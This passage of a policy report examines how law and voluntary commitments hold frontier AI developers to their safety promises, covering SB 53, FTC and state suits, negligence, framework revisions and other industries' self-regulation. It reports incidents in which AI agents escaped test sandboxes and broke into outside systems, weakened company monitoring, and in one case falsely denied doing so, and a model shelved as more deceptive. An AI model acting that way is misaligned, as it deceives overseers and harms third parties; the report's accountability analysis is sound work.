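The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating SB 53 when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and that OpenAI denied this. Only the state can seek the penalty for a breach, though watchdog groups can publicise suspected ones.

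The break-in at Hugging Face in July exposed a gap in the duty to report incidents. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that OpenAI did not have to report it to the state. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the break-in had no known consequences on that scale.

The fourth kind is harder to rule out. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The law's exclusion for tests covers only those designed to elicit this deceptive behaviour. KQED says the exclusion applies to the kind of test OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. Prosecutors would still have to show that the models deceived OpenAI itself, and a model can break out of a test environment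 without deceiving its developer.

The cases OpenAI disclosed in October look closer to this definition. In those cases, agents weakened the company's monitoring, and one agent falsely denied doing so. The public cannot check whether OpenAI reported the cases, because incident reports are confidential. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies.

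SB 53's supporters might reply that its main purpose is to produce information. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the law as a way to learn more about AI risks before adopting stricter policies. The law lets companies design their own safety practices and gives officials ways to check them. The report says California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. After Hugging Face, that seems a fair criticism of the current definition.

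### Safety claims as deceptive advertising

Consumer law applies to a company's statements even if no AI statute does. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone.

Suppose a developer advertises that outside experts try to break every model's safeguards before release, but it has released some models without this test. The FTC can prove from the company's records that the claim is false. A claim that the company "takes safety seriously" is much harder to disprove. The FTC would also have to show that the claim mattered to customers. A hospital choosing software may care a lot about tests for hacking risks, while someone who wants help with a recipe may not.

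Few customers read privacy policies, yet the FTC has often treated a false statement in one as deceptive. The same argument could apply to a safety framework on a company's website, especially if the company uses the framework to win customers.

The FTC can also act against unfair practices, even when a company has made no false statement. It has used this power against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to protect customers' data. The agency must show that a practice causes substantial injury to consumers, that they could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. This power could cover careless testing, but if an AI agent breaks into a system, the victim may be another company that has no consumer relationship with the developer.

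In mid-October 2026, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for information similar to subpoenas. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says they came two weeks after the agency disclosed an inquiry that had begun in the summer. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

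The requested marketing materials would let investigators compare what the companies told customers with what their own staff knew. Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives* reports that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies. The agency has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law.

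According to The News International, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson thinks that if a company tells its AI agents to run a cybersecurity test and they hack someone as a result, the company should be legally responsible for the damage. The FTC would still need a legal basis for each case. Ferguson also helps lead the president's Super Intelligence Force, so he has to enforce the law against AI companies while following an administration policy of relying on their cooperation.

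Even if the FTC wins, it usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can obtain an order that forbids the conduct and may require years of outside assessments. If the company violates the order, the FTC can then seek large penalties. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged violations of a 2012 privacy order. An order against an AI developer could turn a vague promise into specific duties, but only after an investigation during which several generations of models might come and go.

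### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

States have their own consumer protection laws, often with penalties for a first violation. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports their allegation that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing. The suits mostly concern harm to ChatGPT's users, but the same argument could apply to a developer that advertises protection against catastrophic risks and then cuts the tests short.

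California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, is about frontier safety itself. Before suing, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in and then subpoenaed OpenAI. His office says the company did not answer detailed questions about other incidents (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

Bonta brought two claims, neither of them directly under SB 53. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes both:

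- Under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, the state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing, and let agents enter other organisations' systems.
- Under the law of public nuisance, which covers harm to a community or a large number of people, the state argues that the danger of OpenAI's testing outweighs its social value.

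According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these incidents were attacks on outsiders.

The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. The maximum per defendant would be $200,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, but $250 million if it counted 100,000 misled customers. California courts have no fixed formula for counting violations, so the counting method could matter more than the penalty per violation.

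The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and wants a judge to order changes in its practices. That order could do the most for safety because it could control future testing. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

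Bonta may also be able to enforce a binding agreement that OpenAI signed when he cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025. The agreement included safety commitments, among them an internal committee to review each model, according to Politico reporting relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). A promise in such an agreement is more enforceable than the same promise in a blog post, but most developers will never need an attorney general's approval for a restructuring.

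### Investors and customers

Once a company sells shares to the public, a misleading statement about safety can lead to a securities case. An investor who sues for fraud normally has to prove that the statement was false and important, that the company made it knowingly or recklessly, and that it caused the investor's loss. Buyers generally do not have to prove that the company intended to mislead them if the false statement was in the registration document for a share offering.

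Anthropic faced this risk in autumn 2026 as it prepared for an offering that The Wall Street Journal said could raise $100 billion or more. In securities filings, the company warned investors about government scrutiny and announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. A company has stronger reasons to be careful in a securities filing than in an ordinary announcement, because investors can sue over the filing.

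Courts often dismiss claims based on general statements such as "safety is our priority", which they regard as sales talk. A statement that the company completed a named test before release is easier to challenge. But securities law protects shareholders, not the public. If a dangerous shortcut never affects the share price, investors may have nothing to recover.

A customer can avoid some of these problems by writing the promise into a contract. A bank could require its supplier to follow a particular version of the supplier's framework, provide test results and report serious incidents within two days. If the supplier broke those terms, the bank could end the contract or claim compensation without proving that an advertisement had misled anyone.

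The federal government can also use the False Claims Act against companies that sell to it. A contractor that knowingly misrepresents its compliance with an important contract term when it asks for payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Employees who know of the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and receive part of the money recovered. These lawsuits could help expose skipped tests, which outsiders would rarely discover.

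The terms set through procurement depend on what the buyer wants. In 2026, the Pentagon used its position as a customer to demand fewer restrictions on Claude. Unless a contract says otherwise, the supplier can usually keep offering the same model to everyone else.

### Negligence and the standard of care

A person or company harmed by a model may be able to sue the developer for negligence. The plaintiff must show that the developer had a duty to take care, took less care than a reasonable developer would, and so caused the harm.

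If a company wrote in its published framework that a certain test was necessary before release, it will have trouble arguing that nobody could have foreseen the danger or that the test was impractical. US courts commonly accept a company's internal rules as evidence, but breaking one does not automatically make the company negligent, because a company can promise more care than the law requires.

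Other companies' frameworks are also relevant because they show what is normal in the industry. In its SB 53 findings, the legislature calls the creation and use of frameworks an "industry best practice" and states that collective safety depends partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. A claimant could cite both passages, though neither identifies a test that a developer must run.

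A developer cannot escape liability just by copying its competitors. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not equipping their boats with working radios to receive storm warnings, although few owners supplied them. The judges reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

NIST's guidance could also provide some evidence of what a developer should have done, but NIST AI 800-1 is an unfinished draft, and developers may replace its practices with their own. The October 2026 practices on AI agents are more specific about monitoring and containment, but they appeared three months after the Hugging Face break-in, so they are weaker evidence of what OpenAI should have done in July.

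Claimants are already making arguments of this kind. Florida's June 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, includes a negligence claim (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). The plaintiff in *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2026) alleges that Altman overruled his safety team and squeezed months of testing for GPT-4o into one week. In Hawaii, a man has asked a court to pause OpenAI's products there until the company carries out safety measures it has said are needed, as he explains in *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* (Scientific American).

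Causation may be the hardest part to prove. A claimant who proves that the company skipped a test must usually also show that the test would probably have found the problem and that the company would have fixed it.

### An example: one skipped test

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework that outside experts will spend two weeks trying to break the safeguards that keep each new model from helping with serious cyberattacks. A competitor launches early, so the developer releases its model without this test. It still says in the system card that it followed the framework. Two months later, a criminal gets around the safeguards and uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, costing the hospital $40 million.

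The company and the attack are invented. The table gives the likely result of each route, assuming that someone inside the company reveals the missing test.

| Route | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | A penalty of up to $1 million for breaking the framework, and perhaps another for the false statement | The state may seek a higher penalty within the same limits; the hospital receives none of it |
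| **Illinois audit, from 2028** | The auditor should record the breach, and the company must publish a redacted report | The report gives the hospital useful evidence |
| **Consumer law** | The FTC may obtain an order; states may also seek penalties | A stronger case, but still mainly about the false claim |
| **Securities law** | Probably no case unless the share price falls when the truth comes out | Shareholders may sue if the news causes a loss |
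| **Contract** | A customer whose contract includes the promise can demand the test or possibly leave | The hospital can claim only if it has such a contract |
| **Negligence** | No case, because nobody has suffered harm | The hospital can seek its $40 million but must prove causation |

For the negligence claim, a court might apply the Hand formula, named after the judge Learned Hand. Under this formula, failing to take a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the loss (L). For a test that reduces the probability of harm without eliminating it, P is the size of the reduction.

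Suppose the test would have cost $3 million, including the delay, and would have cut the chance of such an attack from 20% to 5%. The expected saving is 0.15 × $40 million = $6 million, twice the test's cost, so skipping it looks careless. If two weeks of lost sales brought the cost to $30 million, skipping the test would look reasonable by the same calculation. The hospital would then rely more heavily on the promise, and argue that the company had considered the test worth its cost until a competitor put the company under time pressure.

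Before the attack, the company in this example risks modest fines, an order and some bad publicity. The most expensive claims arise only after someone has suffered a loss, so they offer little reassurance about a catastrophe whose damages no company could afford to pay.

### Why companies may promise less

The developer in the example would have a much better defence if its framework had promised outside testing only "where appropriate". SB 53 punishes a company for breaking a precise promise but sets no minimum for the promise itself. Vague statements are also safer under consumer and securities law, because they are harder to prove false. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise a company to delete numbers, deadlines and named tests, even though these details make a framework useful to outsiders.

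A company can also put its legal commitments in a separate document from its voluntary ones, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. If it then breaks a promise found only in the voluntary document, it can argue that SB 53's duty to comply does not apply. The state could reply that the statute covers any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. Courts have not settled this question, but the ban on false statements applies whichever document a company uses.

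SB 53 also lets developers change their frameworks, provided they publish any material change and a justification for it within 30 days. A developer might try to drop a test, release a model the next day and announce the change weeks later. The Attorney General could argue that the published framework still applied when the model was released, which seems the better reading of a law meant to inform the public.

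There is some evidence that companies have weakened their promises, but little that the law caused them to. KQED cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development. Competition is at least as plausible a reason, and Anthropic has given it as one.

The law also discourages some kinds of retreat from voluntary promises. A large developer can no longer stop publishing a framework or leave out a required topic, and negligence law may penalise a company that takes much less care than its competitors. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it thought that, without transparency requirements, companies might face incentives to put growth ahead of safety. An analyst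 for the trade group Chamber of Progress objected that the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". That criticism is strongest when a company's framework is vague, because the company can then satisfy the law with documents alone. A legal minimum for tests and safeguards would reduce the problem, because a company could not escape the minimum by rewriting its own promise.

### The federal campaign against state AI laws

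President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 put at risk the most direct of these routes, state law. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considers too burdensome. The administration also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws.

The Justice Department announced the task force on 9 January 2026. It can sue on the grounds that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is overridden by existing federal rules, or is otherwise unlawful, according to an internal memo described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. The task force cannot cancel a law by itself. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the task force with airline deregulation, where Congress expressly barred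 states from regulating prices and routes.

The first two grounds look fairly weak against SB 53. The statute treats Californian and out-of-state developers alike, and in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sales despite its large effects on farmers in other states. No federal statute sets safety requirements for frontier models that could conflict with California's. A free speech challenge might have better prospects. In 2024, a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and moderate controversial content. California could argue that SB 53 is different because it concerns product safety rather than opinions.

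The clearest public result of the campaign so far is the Justice Department's intervention in xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI statute. The statute concerned algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment of people by automated decisions, and not catastrophic risk. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal still singled out Colorado's rules in July 2026, although the state had already repealed them.

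The Justice Department has since created another AI task force, this one to coordinate criminal and civil cases about the misuse of AI. It works with the Super Intelligence Force (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). The department can therefore prosecute harmful uses of AI while contesting state laws meant to prevent them.

The order did not stop states from passing frontier safety laws. Hochul approved the first version of the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order, and Illinois went further the following summer. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, argues in MS NOW's *Justice Department launches "task force" to attack state regulation of AI* that the president has no independent authority to challenge state AI laws or punish states for them. The Justice Department can still ask a court to strike down a state law. Congress could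 override the state laws much more securely, and several federal bills include clauses to do this. Unless such a clause also covered general consumer protection and negligence law, the lawsuits over false claims and careless testing could continue.

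## Whether companies have kept their commitments

Legal penalties for broken promises do not help when a company weakens a promise before it has to act on it, or keeps a promise but causes harm that the promise did not cover. There have been examples of all three problems since 2023. Weakened promises are the easiest to document because the public can compare old and new versions of a company's framework but cannot see most of what happens inside the company.

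### Scores for the White House commitments

The most detailed study of compliance, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored 16 companies on the eight commitments they made to the Biden White House. Seven of the companies signed in July 2023, eight joined that September, and Apple joined a year later.

The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, they split the promise to protect unreleased weights into three: whether the company describes its cybersecurity for weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

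OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). The average was 53%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%. Membership may encourage good practice, but the commitments also made most sense for the members, since some of the other companies hardly develop models at all.

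Results also varied widely between commitments. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated content, though many got full marks only because they made no audio or image models. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and 17% on protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. The paper also gives 22.9% for weights, but this doesn't match its own results. Three companies met two of the three indicators and two others can have met only one each, which makes 8 out of a possible 48, or 17%.

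A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence of action, so the company may still have acted. Companies had promised to protect their model weights but not to publish how they did it, and a detailed account could help a thief. The scores for public reporting are better evidence of non-compliance, because companies had promised to publish that information. Even OpenAI missed two of the seven reporting indicators, on its model's limitations and its appropriate uses. That comes close to a broken promise, although the researchers had to decide for themselves how much detail was enough.

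Some of the points were also easy to earn. All 16 companies got credit for joining a body that shares safety information, because they all belonged to the consortium NIST convened. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, through their testing agreements. Without a comparison from before July 2023, the study cannot show how much of this the companies would have done without the commitments.

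### Grades for frameworks and safety practices

Commitments can be too weak even when companies keep them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Phrases such as "we may consider" received less credit than firm commitments.

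Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and the median company 18%. A framework that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54%, so the median company could have tripled its score by copying its competitors. The gap was widest in governance, where such a framework would have scored 75% and the median was 20%. In this area, companies can adopt practices that banks already use, such as risk committees and internal audits.

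Copying would have helped less with other problems. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and the median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) likewise describes a lack of clear methods for setting acceptable levels of risk. All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. METR's 2026 terms at Anthropic improve on that, though they are part of a separate agreement.

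Stelling and her co-authors worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. They disclose this and publish their reasoning for each score. A bigger limitation is that they graded only what companies promise in their frameworks, so a company could score well without following its framework.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses what companies do as well as what they have promised. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including testing, whistleblower protection and current harms. They used public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and answers from the five companies that completed a survey.

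| Company | White House commitments, Wang and colleagues | Framework, Stelling and colleagues | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

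The columns measure different things, so OpenAI's fall from 83% to 33% doesn't mean its behaviour got worse. Meta's framework scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind's because it contained firmer promises about modelling threats and monitoring released models. But Google DeepMind did better in the index, which also counts testing and research.

The index also has weaknesses. The experts could weight the indicators within each area as they liked, and they had to assume that companies' official reports were true. Companies get credit on two indicators for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence, which are poor measures of how carefully they test their models. The three studies still rank the companies in a fairly similar order, and no company scored near the top of a scale that measured the quality of its safety work.

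### Missing frameworks and system cards

Promises to publish a document by a set date are the easiest to check. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments were due to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Twelve eventually did, but Stelling and colleagues list six that had not, including Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The total exceeds the original 16 signatories because some companies signed after the summit. More than a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai to publish frameworks. Among the leading American developers, xAI had only a draft in February 2025 and finished its framework that August.

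xAI also provides the clearest case of a missing system card. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without one, although its framework committed it to share evaluation results, and published a card only the following month. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4's hacking abilities exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework, which the company then left out of the final version. A draft is not a settled promise, but removing a limit just after a product has exceeded it gives outsiders good reason to doubt the next one.

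Two other cases from 2025 are less clear. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card about three weeks later. It had described the first version as experimental, which is a weak excuse because the public could already use the model. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model. The commitments OpenAI signed in July 2023 covered models more powerful than those then available, including GPT-4. GPT-4.1 was more powerful than GPT-4, so OpenAI's defence holds only if the threshold rises as the technology improves.

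A large developer that repeated xAI's omission today could face a fine under California's SB 53.

### How companies have revised their frameworks

Companies have weakened commitments much more often than outsiders have caught them breaking one. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. The companies significantly changed 306 existing commitments, and in 230 of those cases (75%) they weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

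Companies also added 173 new commitments, which made their frameworks longer. If all of these count as improvements, 230 of the 479 changes, or 48%, still weakened older commitments.

Zhu counts a dropped promise to pause the same as a small change in procedure, so the table below includes an example from each of eight major revisions. "Weakened" includes commitments that a company removed or moved elsewhere.

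| Revision | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Example | Company's explanation of the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | A promise to pause if safeguards fall behind becomes one to reduce the interim risk promptly | None found |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | Continued access for outside researchers and governments becomes optional testing by third parties | None found |
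| xAI, August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | A promise of outside tests of safeguards disappears | None published |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | The threshold for automated research no longer gives a doubled rate of progress as an example | Said it had "sharpened" its definitions |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | A promise to pause alone comes to depend on competitors | A long public explanation |
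| Meta, 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | "Do not release" becomes "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models | Listed in the change log |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | A stronger security standard | Included in a list of changes |
| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | A numerical limit on dishonest answers becomes a general test of acceptable risk | None published |

Meta's change was smaller than the new wording suggests, because the old text already allowed a release once safeguards had reduced the risk to a moderate level. The new text also calls for strong evidence that the safeguards can withstand attacks.

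In one small case, Microsoft weakened a promise to match the law. It used to promise a discussion every six months about how to improve its framework, and now promises one at least every twelve months. Microsoft wrote in its change log that this was to "align with regulatory obligations".

Companies often leave such changes out of their public explanations. Under Zhu's strict measure, a change counts as disclosed only if a reader could learn what kind of commitment changed and in which direction. By this measure, companies failed to disclose 64% of changes (70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings). If vague mentions also count, the overall figure falls to 30%, and the rates for weakenings and strengthenings are almost the same. Companies therefore seem to be vaguer about weakenings than strengthenings, but no more likely to omit them.

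These figures are approximate. Claude models did much of the classification, and no second person checked it independently. When two other Claude models classified a sample of 50 commitments, the share of weakenings came out at 77% and 78%, compared with 85% in the study's own results for that sample. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study, though the results hardly favour it.

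### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's February 2026 revision is the most disputed. It made the company's promise to delay depend on competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was stricter. It committed the company to pause training if a model became too capable for the existing security, and in some circumstances to delete the weights of a finished model that the company could not secure well enough. The 2026 version dropped the promise to delete weights.

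Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was scientific uncertainty about the risk from its models. The models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave unclear results, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish. Anthropic found that this uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act.

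Anthropic also blamed the looser promises on a political climate hostile to regulation, and said that a company acting alone might be unable to meet the policy's higher requirements. As an example, it cited a RAND report that called the security needed to protect model weights from the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". In return for the looser promises, Anthropic introduced its risk reports, roadmap and outside reviews, and two months later it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust a bigger role in those reviews.

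thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. But the policy had always allowed revisions, and Anthropic says it made this one before its models reached the higher levels. On that account, it weakened the promise without breaking it. Still, a promise to pause is most valuable when a pause would be expensive, and Anthropic withdrew this one as that point approached. Anyone who had relied on it was left in much the same position as if Anthropic had broken it.

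Anthropic's main competitors have also retreated from promises to pause, which at least one reviewer for the Future of Life Institute called a "moving goalpost". In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind said they supported the option of a joint pause. Each wanted other well-resourced developers, including those in China, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None offered to pause first, and their proposals did not define what would start or end the pause.

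### Releases that companies held back

Anthropic and OpenAI have both kept profitable models off the market, so companies have not only retreated from their commitments. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only a handful of trusted organisations, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The model had found thousands of unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser. It could also write working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run.

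Anthropic held back its most capable model from general sale for about two months, until it released Fable 5. This had some commercial benefits, since it advertised the model's abilities and made it attractive to security teams, but selling it to everyone would probably have earned more.

OpenAI made a similar sacrifice in September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before a planned October release. According to Reuters, OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

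These decisions show that managers will sometimes delay a product for safety reasons. They are weaker evidence that published frameworks bind a company. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, and OpenAI's 2025 framework set capability thresholds in three areas, which did not include alignment. A different chief executive, or the same one under more commercial pressure, could have released either model without clearly violating a published threshold.

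Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are better evidence of a framework working. The company applied them in May 2025, when it could not be sure whether a model had passed its threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic says that having to comply with its own policy led it to develop better classifiers for blocking dangerous requests, and it describes the burden as reasonable. Nine months later, it loosened the promises that might have been much more burdensome, which suggests that the policy worked best when compliance was manageable.

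### The agent incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, which it had promised the White House it would do. But none of the eight White House commitments required a company to contain the models it was testing. OpenAI's own framework required strong safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and the company had not yet confirmed that any model had reached it. On the public evidence, OpenAI appears to have kept its promise to test, but this did not prevent the break-in. This assessment could change if California proves its claim that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing.

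Anthropic's limits on military use raise a similar problem. The company held to them in 2026, when it gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of Claude. Reporters later asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about Claude's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed about 120 children. According to the Future of Life Institute, he answered that he didn't know how the military had used Claude, but that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

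The agent incidents also show how well companies detect and disclose such problems. Anthropic itself reported the four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems, which counts in its favour even though its barriers had failed. OpenAI evidently kept some record of the times it lost control of agents, since it gave California a total, but the public learned that total from the state's lawsuit.

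Disclosure was slower in Australia. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI may have known in June and taken about three months to warn the government, or its monitoring may have missed the intrusion until September.

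A company that reports no incidents may have had none, missed them or kept quiet about them. Ranking developers by how many incidents they disclose would therefore penalise those that look hardest and publish most. Reporting laws could make the numbers easier to compare, but the numbers would still depend on what counts as an incident. New York's 72-hour deadline, for example, applies only to "critical" safety incidents, and Australia's prime minister described the direct effects of the Medicare breach as minor.

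## What self-regulation has achieved in other industries

AI companies have made public safety commitments only since 2023, too short a time to show how well self-regulation will work over time. Chemical manufacturers, nuclear power companies and aircraft makers have checked parts of their own safety work for decades. Of these, the nuclear industry has the best reputation, and it also has a powerful federal regulator.

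### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans already distrusted chemical companies, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish between them. The share with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's trade association responded in the late 1980s with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that every member had to adopt.

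The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices. They required companies to set goals but did not specify how ambitious the goals had to be. The pollution code, for example, required an "ongoing reduction" of waste, which a company could satisfy by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

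These details come from King and Lenox's 2000 paper *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, which tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below it.

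Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, relative to other plants of their type. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, but that method relies on the relatively few firms that joined or left during the study. There is therefore only weak evidence that Responsible Care made its members' performance worse, and no evidence that it made them cleaner. The whole chemical industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction without having done better than non-members.

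Later studies found worse results for pollution but better results for accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants between 1988 and 2001. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%, but a second statistical method put the benefit at 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Companies may have tried harder to prevent accidents because an explosion destroys their own property, while pollution mostly harms other people.

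From 2005, the association required members to be certified by independent auditors. Its earlier system of reviews by industry peers had not made members very open. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, describe a 1998 test in which campaigners asked plants about their safety and environmental policies. Only 25% of the plants were willing and able to share the information the programme required.

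Third-party certification did not measurably improve results either. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. In a 2014 version of the accident study, Li and colleagues suggest that companies may already have been following the safety rules out of self-interest.

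Another possible reason is that the auditors certified management practices, and a company can have good procedures and still pollute heavily. The audits promised under the White House accord have a similar weakness, because they check whether a company's controls work as the company intended.

### Nuclear power: inspectors with a regulator behind them

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 led a presidential panel to recommend a new safety body for the nuclear industry. Plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants with help from experienced staff on loan from other operators. Ellis, a former head of INPO, attributes its success partly to numerical grades, tough language, follow-up checks and pressure from other companies. INPO keeps its assessments confidential, but a plant's owner may pay more for insurance after a poor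 one.

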